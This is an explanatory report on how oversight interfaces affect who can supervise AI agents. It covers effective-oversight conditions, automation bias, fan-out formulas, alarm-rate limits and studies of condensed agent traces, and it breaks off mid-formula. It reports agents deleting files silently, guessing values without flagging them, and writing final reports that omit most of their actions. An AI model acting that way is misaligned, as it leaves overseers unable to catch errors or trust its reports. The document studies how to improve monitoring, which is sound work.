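# How the Design of Oversight Interfaces Affects Who Can Supervise AI Systems

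## What an overseer does and what the interface must supply

An oversight interface is the set of displays and controls through which a person follows, reviews, approves, overrides or stops an AI system. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the system and who has the power to change or halt what it does. Power plants and aircraft have had similar interfaces for decades. Many newer ones are built for overseeing agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. An agent's overseer may be anyone with a computer.

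Suppose an office manager asks an agent to tidy a shared folder by renaming 400 invoices to one pattern, deleting the duplicates and correcting the spreadsheet that lists them. Two of the invoices are from the same supplier for the same amount, a month apart. The agent treats them as duplicates and deletes one.

To catch this, the manager has to see that a deletion happened or is about to happen, which file it concerns, and what both files contain. The screen may never show the deletion, since agents can edit or delete files silently (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). The manager also has to know that the agent matched files on supplier and amount, that a monthly bill repeats both, and whether the deleted file is in a recycle bin or gone for good. The manager then has to decide whether to let the run continue, refuse this one deletion, change the rule,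 or halt everything and check the other files. The interface must supply a control that carries out that decision, such as a refuse button, an undo, a box for a new instruction or a stop control (any means of halting a running system).

A real agent produces far more to look at than this. Its trace, the record of its steps, stated reasons and results, can include plans, tool calls, tool inputs and exchanges with other software modules, and often grows faster than a person can read. The overseer's work also starts before the agent does. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers and identifies four forms of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company and nearly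 all used agents several times a week, so the office manager probably does less of each.

### When oversight is effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically one with authority to influence its operations or effects. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), which reports on a 2025 research seminar, adds that the person monitors and intervenes in order to reduce risks sufficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also requires oversight to be deliberate, meaning that somebody must assign the role and train the person for it. The office manager, who only wanted a tidy folder, does not meet this stricter definition. In practice, much oversight of agents is done by users like this, although European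 law requires assigned and competent overseers for high-risk systems.

Sterz and colleagues then ask when such a person actually reduces risk. Their answer is a set of four conditions, each necessary and all four together sufficient:

- **Causal power.** The person can do something that changes the outcome. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the risk, and about which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
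- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders, the condition fails.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system, and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour, may have the power, the knowledge and the self-control, and does harm with them.

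All of this comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

An interface can supply much of the power and knowledge an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues list five technical features that help: options for intervening, adjustable processes and displays, explanations and logs, readable inputs and outputs, and a preselection of the outputs most in need of review. They link each feature to causal power or epistemic access, and none to self-control or intentions, which they say depend on factors such as training, exhaustion, motivation and job design. Even power depends only partly on the interface, because an employee also needs the authority to press a stop button.

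That division seems a little too neat, since a monotonous interface can tire an overseer's attention and a better one would presumably tire it less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with ill or conflicting intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a small study of eight university tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's chats with students. A filter for choosing which conversations to read made the task more stimulating. The tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered, and no change to the interface fixed that, because nothing linked their corrections to the assistant's behaviour.

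### Four stages, and how a person drops out of each

Engineers studied this kind of work, which they called supervisory control, long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare it to managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report summaries of the results. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's job. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. In larger systems, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. Sheridan's *Automation* counts diagnosing a problem as a separate function, which fits the invoice case because noticing that a file has gone is different from working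 out why.

No supervisor can follow everything in a complex system, so Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the system to provide all the information appropriate to a decision and no more, in the most understandable form. It should also alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results. This is still a good specification, but "no more" is hard to satisfy because the designer has to guess in advance which facts a decision will depend on. The decision about the two invoices depends on their dates, which a summary by supplier and amount would leave out.

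*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. An agent given a goal and access to a folder automates all four to a high degree, and the overseer must be able to go through the same stages again, at least for the actions that matter.

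The interface can break that second pass at any of its four stages. If the screen reports only "folder tidied", the manager never learns that a file was deleted. If the deletion appears at line 1,140 of an unsorted trace, the manager has little hope of finding it or working out what it means. Gaube and colleagues distinguish these problems as the availability, detection and interpretation of cues. A screen whose only button is "continue" leaves the manager no decision to make, and a stop control that takes effect after the agent finishes its current batch is too late to save the file. A good summary automates part of the analysis without shutting the manager out, because the manager can still check it. But a person shut out of any one stage cannot oversee the agent, however well the interface supports the other three.

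### Approving, watching and reviewing

Overseers also differ in when they act and in what happens if they do nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a gate with a switch. A person acts as a gate when the process produces nothing without their approval of each output. A person acts as a switch when the process runs by default and they watch it and can prevent, modify or override what it does. If the overseer is away, an agent behind a gate waits, while an agent with a switch keeps working, even if it is deleting things. The usual scales of automation understate this difference by placing the two one step apart, as though a right of veto were just a slightly weaker form of approval.

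Baum and Laux call watching in real time "synchronous oversight". In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews logs or samples later and can change only what the system does in future, like the tutors reading last week's chats. The difference is whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, not how much time has passed. If the agent's changes sit in a draft copy of the folder until Friday, a review on Friday can still save the invoice, but a review one second after a permanent deletion is too late. Designers can therefore make later review preventive by holding changes back, though this causes delay. Baum and Laux also describe anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits before the run, for instance by denying the agent permission to delete.

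Baum and Laux also argue that approving outputs is not in itself oversight. Faas and colleagues summarize their view as saying that an approval step a person passes routinely provides no oversight. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, since someone who reads every request carefully prevents harm whether or not this is called oversight, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can fill both roles. Still, it means that a log full of approvals shows little more than that somebody was present.

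### How attention fails

Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. Suppose the manager comes back from lunch to an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The prompt reads "Delete 14 files?" The manager can understand the question without knowing that the agent has moved on to last year's folder, or that its next step will overwrite the spreadsheet. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators of industrial plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over manual control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An approval prompt doesn't give the manager that kind of preparation time.

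Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence says it is wrong. Suppose the same prompt includes the line "duplicates verified", but the file list beside it shows two different dates. A manager who approves because of that line shows this bias. Sterz and colleagues observe that the bias becomes more likely as a system becomes more reliable, because it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and that a long period without bad consequences can produce "learned carelessness". The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took a related shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, which works until a fault appears that no test covers. One possible remedy is to have people judge a case themselves before they see the machine's answer. According to Sterz and colleagues, this seems to reduce the answer's influence on them,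 though they also like the system less.

Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about process plants and flight decks, explained why better automation does not remove these problems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. Her central irony is that the operator must check the work of a system that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. A plant operator might see normal readings for weeks and then face a fault the controls cannot handle. The operator's skills will have faded from lack of practice, and there may be only minutes to work out the state of the plant. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a source effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down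 numbers without noticing what they are.

The half-hour figure probably does not apply directly to agents, because an agent's trace, unlike a steady dial, is full of activity, and overseers have too much to read as often as too little. But the events that matter are still rare in both cases. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" also still applies, and an agent that deletes the wrong invoice without any visible sign does not meet it.

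### Counting catches and false alarms

Comparing two interfaces requires a measure of how well people oversee with each. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. Two rates then describe the overseer's performance. The catch rate is the share of errors or dangerous actions that the overseer detects and blocks or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the overseer blocks or changes.

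The numbers below are invented. They suppose that reviewers judge 200 proposed actions, 20 of them dangerous, under four arrangements.

| Arrangement (invented data) | Dangerous actions blocked, of 20 | Catch rate | Harmless actions blocked, of 180 | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions, of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 180 | – |
| Short summary of each action | 8 | 40% | 9 | 5% | 179 | 1.4 |
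| Summary plus a red warning on every action | 18 | 90% | 90 | 50% | 108 | 1.3 |
| Before-and-after view of each file | 16 | 80% | 9 | 5% | 187 | 2.5 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because approving everything unread catches nothing but still gives 90 per cent correct decisions, which is one more correct decision than with the short summary. The catch rate alone is also misleading, because the red warnings raise it the most by making reviewers suspicious of everything. The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), the standard measure in signal detection theory of how well reviewers can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, separate from how suspicious they are. It is the z-score of the catch rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, where a z-score is the rate's position on the standard normal curve. Zero means that the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of action apart. The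 red warnings leave d′ about where it was, while the before-and-after view raises it, so only that view has helped people tell the difference.

In ordinary use, far fewer than one in ten actions would be dangerous. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous and the rates for the before-and-after view stay the same, reviewers catch 8 of them and block about 500 harmless ones, or roughly 60 false alarms for every dangerous action caught. The rates may well change, given what Bainbridge says about watching for rare events.

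These rates also describe only the people who could use the interface. If the before-and-after view marks deleted text by colour alone, someone who works with a screen reader (software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille) cannot tell which text was deleted, even if they know the supplier's billing better than anyone else in the office. Someone who has never seen a file comparison may be little better off. Evaluating any oversight interface therefore means asking both how well overseers do with it and who can use it to oversee at all.

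## How many agents one person can watch

The office manager might run several agents at once. While one tidies the invoices, a second could answer suppliers' emails and a third could prepare the quarterly accounts. Each new agent takes over more of the manager's work but leaves less attention for the others. Researchers who study robots and drones have a simple formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once. The formula shows how much a display can raise or lower that number. It is much less reliable for predicting how many AI agents someone can safely run, and its estimates are probably too high.

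### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited ability to pay attention, remember and decide. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how demanding a task was. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, people rate a task after finishing it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also choose which scale in each pair mattered more, and these choices set the weights in the final score. The questionnaire is quick and fits almost any job. But overseers who never noticed a problem won't report the effort of dealing with it, so a low score may mean either that the interface is good or that the overseer missed problems.

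Another measure is utilisation, the share of time a person is busy with the task. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Utilisation is a crude measure, because it counts ten minutes of diagnosing a fault the same as ten minutes of routine clicking.

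Researchers can also measure how much attention an interface takes by giving people a second task and seeing how much of it they complete. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine someone who steers a robot through a wood while counting bullfinches. If a new control panel lets that person count more birds without slowing the robot, the panel must take less attention. In one experiment they describe, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot, and they completed many more sums when the robot handled more of the driving. This method suits studies of agent supervision well because most people who run agents have other work to do.

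### The fan-out formula

The formula uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to check the machine and correct it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use a machine's tolerance of neglect to work out how its autonomy and interface together free a person for other tasks.

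One full cycle of running and checking lasts NT + IT, and the machine needs the person for IT of that. Each machine therefore takes up a share of IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. Fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "+ 1" is the machine that the person is checking while the others run.

Suppose two people supervise identical agents, each of which can run for 9 minutes unattended. One person can scan an agent's trace and finish a check in 1 minute, which gives a fan-out of 10. The other needs 3 minutes, perhaps because a screen reader reads the trace aloud line by line, and has a fan-out of 4. These numbers are illustrative, but whenever checks are short compared with runs, tripling the checking time cuts capacity by more than half. The agents and both people's judgement are the same, so the six-agent difference comes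 from the interface alone. For the slower checker to supervise 10 agents with the same interface, each agent would have to run for 27 minutes unattended.

Olsen and Goodrich therefore advise designers to concentrate on making interaction easier. They also warn that the two quantities affect each other. A robot that accepts instructions only in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more time than the extra autonomy saves.

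Cummings and Mitchell add a third quantity, waiting time (WT). A machine that needs help may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed the problem. Both kinds of delay go into the denominator:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

| Neglect time (illustrative) | Checking time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | none | 10 |
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 4 |
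| 9 minutes | 3 minutes | none | 4 |
| 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 2.8 |

A 2-minute wait reduces the number of agents the faster checker can manage by as much as tripling the checking time would. Cummings and Mitchell stress that even these figures are upper limits, because they leave the person no spare time. If people perform worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, the faster checker can manage seven agents and the slower one two, not counting any waiting.

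The formula counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of checking. This makes sense for a drone that may fly into danger while it waits, and it is about right for an agent that is still deleting files. It is too strict for an agent that has paused to ask a question, because waiting only delays its work.

### Experiments with several vehicles

Simulation studies before 2008 had found that one operator could control from one to 12 uncrewed aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were. Cummings and Mitchell studied how operators spent their time. They trained 12 people, nine with some piloting experience, to supervise four simulated aircraft that had to hit targets on a schedule. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operators replanned when targets or threats changed. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

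The operators worked with four versions of the schedule display, with three people using each. The plainest was a table of text. Another showed the same information as a coloured timeline. A third also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to relieve them. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

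Most of the waiting happened because nobody had noticed that an aircraft needed help. These lapses accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, far more than queues did. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured delays into the formula, predicted capacity in the harder session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. It fell least with the veto display, so automating the routine commands helped but did not remove the problem.

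The display with recommendations did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule and lost track of what the aircraft were doing. In the harder session, queues and unnoticed problems both lasted longer than with the veto display. Three people used each display, so this is weak evidence about that particular design. It is still a plausible warning about adding an assistant to an oversight screen, because the assistant's suggestions also take up the user's attention.

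Too little work also causes problems. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes four-hour simulations that needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer mostly paid attention, but the runner-up, only 1 per cent behind, was distracted for nearly a third of the session and did well by checking back periodically. Perhaps an interface for slow-running agents should make brief, regular checks easy, since overseers are unlikely to watch it continuously for hours.

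People also differ in how well they supervise several agents at once. Ahmed, de Visser and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Modelling of Networked Human-Automation Performance Using Working Memory Capacity*, analysed an experiment in which people supervised several uncrewed aircraft. Heavier task loads and poorer messages affected performance to a degree that depended on the person's working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind while using them. Chen and Barnes (2012), in *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, found that video-game experience and the ability to control one's attention influenced how well people managed a team of simulated ground robots alongside other tasks.

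An employer could select gamers with good memories, but this would exclude many people who understand the work. Olsen and Goodrich point out that supervisors of several robots have to remember each robot's state and abilities and the mode their own controls are in. A display could show much of this information. That would presumably help people with less working memory most, though these experiments do not establish that it would.

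### Alarm floods and notifications

Control room operators in chemical plants and refineries have a similar problem, but they monitor thousands of sensors instead of a few agents. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms.

The process industries have since agreed on rough limits for alarm rates. Under EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, a long-run average below one alarm every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. Under ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, about one alarm per operator in ten minutes is acceptable, about two is the most that is manageable, and ten or more is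 a flood.

The fan-out formula allows more interruptions than these limits do. Ten agents that each run for 9 minutes and then need a 1-minute check require ten checks every ten minutes, which in a refinery would count as a permanent alarm flood. Even the slower checker, with four agents on a 12-minute cycle, has to make more than three checks every ten minutes.

Plant alarms are only roughly comparable to agent requests. An alarm usually interrupts other duties and may require a difficult diagnosis, whereas an agent's request might be a simple question about a file name. The alarm limits are also based more on industrial experience than on controlled experiments, and nobody has established equivalent limits for agents. But the mismatch suggests that few people could keep up the pace the formula describes, even before answering many approval prompts reduces their attention.

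Under the alarm standard ISA-18.2, an alarm signals an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so "task finished" belongs in a list that the overseer reads when convenient, while "about to overwrite the only copy" should interrupt them. Designers should also group notifications by cause. If an expired shared password stops ten agents within seconds, the overseer needs one message about the password instead of one for each agent.

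Agents can resolve some questions without asking the overseer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one intermittently available person. An agent can search old records for the answer, work on other parts of its task, or put a question in the person's queue and withdraw it if a search succeeds. They prove that no rule that ranks the agents one by one can always find the best order for the questions, because the value of answering one depends on which others are waiting. Their own method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules in 864 simulated cases. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, even when rushed, so it is a guide to scheduling questions and not to the quality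 of oversight.

### People who run several AI agents

Running agents in parallel is already common among heavy users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of usage data from OpenAI's agent Codex, reports that more than 10 per cent of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Among OpenAI's own workers, 28.6 per cent regularly oversee five or more, according to a blog post about the study with the same main title (2026). A worker at the 99th percentile there generated 71 hours of agent activity in a day, which nobody could watch in full. OpenAI does not limit its staff's usage, so the staff figures may indicate where other workplaces are heading but do not describe them now.

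For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents. Eight of them usually ran three at a time. In an ordinary setup, participants' maximums ranged from three to eight, although one person could hand small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. All 14 found the coordination and monitoring a burden. They most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. One participant would come across a session "stuck there". Delays from unnoticed problems also dominated the drone experiment.

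One reason the formula fits such work poorly is that agents' runs vary so much in length. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work independently for anywhere from minutes to hours. An average neglect time doesn't show the queue that forms when several runs end together. Suppose the ten agents from the earlier example all stop at once. If each check takes 1 minute, the last agent waits 9 minutes and the average wait is 4.5 minutes, which reduces fan-out from 10 to about 2.6. A smaller group would have a shorter queue, and if runs always ended together, the fan-out given by the formula would match the size of the group at between four and five agents.

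Checking time also grows with the length of the run. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on the website of Anthropic's Claude, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning he found three sets of proposed code changes. If reviewing all three took 10 minutes, the formula would allow him 43 such agents, which would leave him well over a hundred sets of changes to review before the next night. In practice, he usually runs three or four sessions at once. If a run that lasts twice as long produces twice as much to check, NT / IT stays the same and fan-out does not rise.

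Coding agents write faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. At 40 tokens a second, 9 minutes of continuous output would take over an hour to read, and fan-out would be barely above one. The actual gap is smaller because agents spend part of their time waiting for other software. But anyone who supervises ten agents reads only a small part of what they produce, and depends on the interface to select the right part.

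Errors that give no signal undermine the idea of neglect time, because the formula works only if somebody can tell when performance has dropped below the acceptable level. An overseer can see that a robot is stuck behind a tree, but an agent that has deleted the wrong invoice carries on as before. This is a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks and gives no warning, so the overseer has no cue to start an interaction. The developers in Long and colleagues' interviews intervened mostly when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took longer than expected, and none of these cues would reveal an agent that is working smoothly on the wrong thing.

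Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose to partly address this problem by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person believes it can. Their study found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate capacity. For an agent with silent defects, the believed time could easily be much longer than the real one, so the overseer would appear to have a high fan-out while catching few of the errors. False alarms also distort the count, because the overseer spends time checking agents that were doing fine. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise the standard model for ignoring false alarms.

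The formula also has no separate term for the time it takes to switch between agents. Someone who turns from one agent to another has to recall what the second was asked to do, what it has tried and why. Cummings and Mitchell recognised this but could not separate switching time from the rest of the interaction time, because mouse movements don't show when a person has finished reorienting. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed concentrated on one window and then could not remember, or even find, the instructions given in another. Switching is probably harder between agents than between identical drones, since one agent may be fixing a payment page while another writes tests for a different product.

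Long and colleagues then built an interface to reduce these difficulties and tested it with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. The tool maps which tasks depend on each other, keeps a summary of every session, and has a dashboard where an agent's card blinks when the agent needs input. Each participant had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six similar tasks without it.

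The tool was a clear success by the usual measures of workload and fan-out. With it, they completed tasks 63 per cent faster, and the average number of agents they ran at their busiest moment rose from 2.3 to 3.3. On a seven-point scale, they rated the mental effort of tracking agents at 2.8, down from 4.6, and how well they noticed agents that had finished or needed them at 6.2, up from 3.6.

However, their sense of control hardly changed. Ratings of whether their interventions had redirected an agent went from 3.9 to 4.1, which was not a significant difference. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference. Some participants felt they knew the work less well, because the manual tracking that the tool replaced had kept refreshing their memory. One described "giving up my internal representation".

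Participants in the experiment did not have to review code, so the results cannot show whether people who ran the extra agent caught fewer mistakes. The results do suggest that knowing which agent needs attention and judging its work are separate design problems. A status card can solve the first, but the second depends on how the interface presents the work.

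## How an agent's work is shown to the overseer

Researchers have recently tried several ways to condense or rearrange an agent's traces so that overseers can judge its work without reading everything. The new displays mostly make checking faster and people more confident in their verdicts. It is much less clear whether they help people catch more errors, and in one careful experiment the number caught seems not to have changed.

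### What current interfaces show

Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft, contains most of the elements in use today. Its user supervises an agent that works in a web browser, runs code and handles files. The user first sees a plan, which they can edit. While the agent works, one panel lists each action in words, and another shows the browser live and stores screenshots at regular intervals. An icon beside an action brings up the matching screenshot. The user can collapse a group of actions into a short summary. The final answer appears with an account of how the agent reached it.

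Commercial assistants often link to the web pages they used, but Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) point out in *HANSEL* that such a link may open the page without the filters, search terms or sort order that the agent applied. Someone who follows the link to check an agent's answer about "the cheapest student apartment in Detroit" may see a different list from the one the agent used.

Some developers have removed detail because few people read it. Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in a forum post (as bcherny) that a 2026 change hid the model's thinking from the screen "since most people don't look at it". Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning their agents displayed, or gave up reading it, because there was too much.

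### Too much detail or too little

Most steps in an agent's trace don't help a person check its answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam reviewed 96 runs of web agents and marked the steps a person would need to check the result. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three counted as evidence. The others included loading home pages, scrolling and searches that found nothing useful.

Summaries give an overseer less to read, but they can leave out the step that went wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents did in 5,851 sessions from real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries are meant to omit some things, but omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions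 where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. An overseer therefore can't treat a sparse report as a warning of trouble.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked at what people miss when they have both the detail and the summaries. Their first study put 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, in front of Magentic-UI. Each ran three tasks at the same time:

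- **Adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart.** One of nine completed attempts was wrong. The log recorded three added items, the browser had added two, and the participant believed the log.
- **Listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site.** Five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent never scrolled through the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible.
- **Working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.** Ten of 12 attempts were wrong.

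In the aquarium task, the agent often failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Some failures came from unclear requirements rather than from participants not looking. Of the three participants who noticed that the aquarium's price varies by day, one wanted the average price, one the highest, and one weekend prices only. Others changed what they wanted after seeing the first results. A display can't show people whether an answer is correct before they have decided what counts as correct, but it can show them that they need to decide.

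### Three ways to condense a trace

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three alternative displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made. It mostly did not show the order of events.

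The aquarium question shows how these differ. The family has two adults and two children, aged five and two, and plans four visits a year. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the older child's ticket costs $30, the younger child goes free and the passes cost $250. Four visits cost 4 × (2 × $40 + $30) = $440, so the passes save $190. An agent that can't find the older child's price and guesses $20 gets a total of $400 and reports a saving of $150. Its plan and arithmetic are right, and the only error is the guessed price.

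| Display | What it would show about the child's ticket | What the overseer must do to catch the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer alone | Nothing, only "$150 saved" | Redo the task |
| Full trace | One line about an estimate, among many others | Find and read that line |
| Flowchart | A box marked "find ticket prices" | Open the screenshot and notice that the price is missing |
| Citation | The price, linked to a screenshot | Click the link and notice that the price is missing |
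| Specification | An unticked requirement and an assumption, "child's price estimated" | Read the list |

The specification display can also show things the agent did not do. On the aquarium's website, visitors must tick a box to claim the price for Washington residents, and the agent consistently left it unticked. A flowchart of actions omits this because leaving a box unticked is not an action, but a list of assumptions can include "the family lives outside Washington".

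The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. If the agent had written down $20 as the child's price without mentioning that it was a guess, the specification display would still have shown a tick.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged finished answers with each display. They caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with citations and 65 per cent with the specification. They also accepted the correct answer every time with the specification, so they weren't just rejecting more answers. But each percentage comes from 23 judgements, so the best and worst displays differ by only six. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier.

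If the advantage is real, the most likely reason is that a list of requirements gives people something to compare with the answer, whereas a flowchart gives them a story to follow. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two displays conveyed unwarranted confidence. The specification may have worked partly because it was slightly annoying and made people look things up. They took about 525 seconds per task with it, compared with about 390 with either of the others, and went back to the original trace more often. Some complained that it took facts out of context.

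### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often justified it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote, "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical." Others were reassured by the presence of supporting evidence, even though they hadn't opened all of it.

Judging an answer by its plan is reasonable, since an agent with an absurd plan will probably get the wrong answer, but current agents nearly always produce sensible-looking plans, whether their answers are right or wrong. In signal detection terms, a sensible plan makes people more willing to accept an answer without helping them tell good answers from bad. The errors tend to be inside a step, like the guessed ticket price, and a display that only names the steps hides them.

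*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found the same weakness in a much larger experiment. The 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking flights. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

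Three of the six plans had flaws. Among the people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79 and 97 per cent, depending on the task and group, trusted the flawed plan to produce a correct result. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate. In all four groups, trust matched the plan's actual quality only about half the time. Editing also lowered the average scores of the three perfect plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

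Checking individual actions helped more, at least in one task. The assistant had to plan a trip to Japan and often picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. About 5 per cent of runs succeeded when it worked alone, against about 22 per cent when people could check each action. The screen showed them a specific choice that they could compare with the request. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time, and today's agents presumably write better plans. Trust in a plan is therefore more often justified, but people are probably less likely to suspect the flaws that remain.

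These findings are consistent with research on AI explanations from before agents were common. That research mostly concerned systems that gave a single recommendation. Researchers hoped that showing the reasons would help users accept good advice and reject bad advice, but the results were mixed. As He and colleagues summarise them, explanations reduced over-reliance in some settings and under-reliance in others, with little consistency. Some made users think they understood a system better than they did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. One plausible reason for the inconsistency is that an explanation helps only if it lets someone check the answer faster than they could work it out themselves.

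### A better display and what 12 people can show

The third study tested a display that combined the best parts of the earlier ones. It kept the full trace and added requirements and assumptions, each linked to highlighted passages in the text and screenshots. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants from a large technology company judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with a close copy of Magentic-UI. Half the answers were wrong.

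Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread between individual results. For two separate groups, the formula is:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

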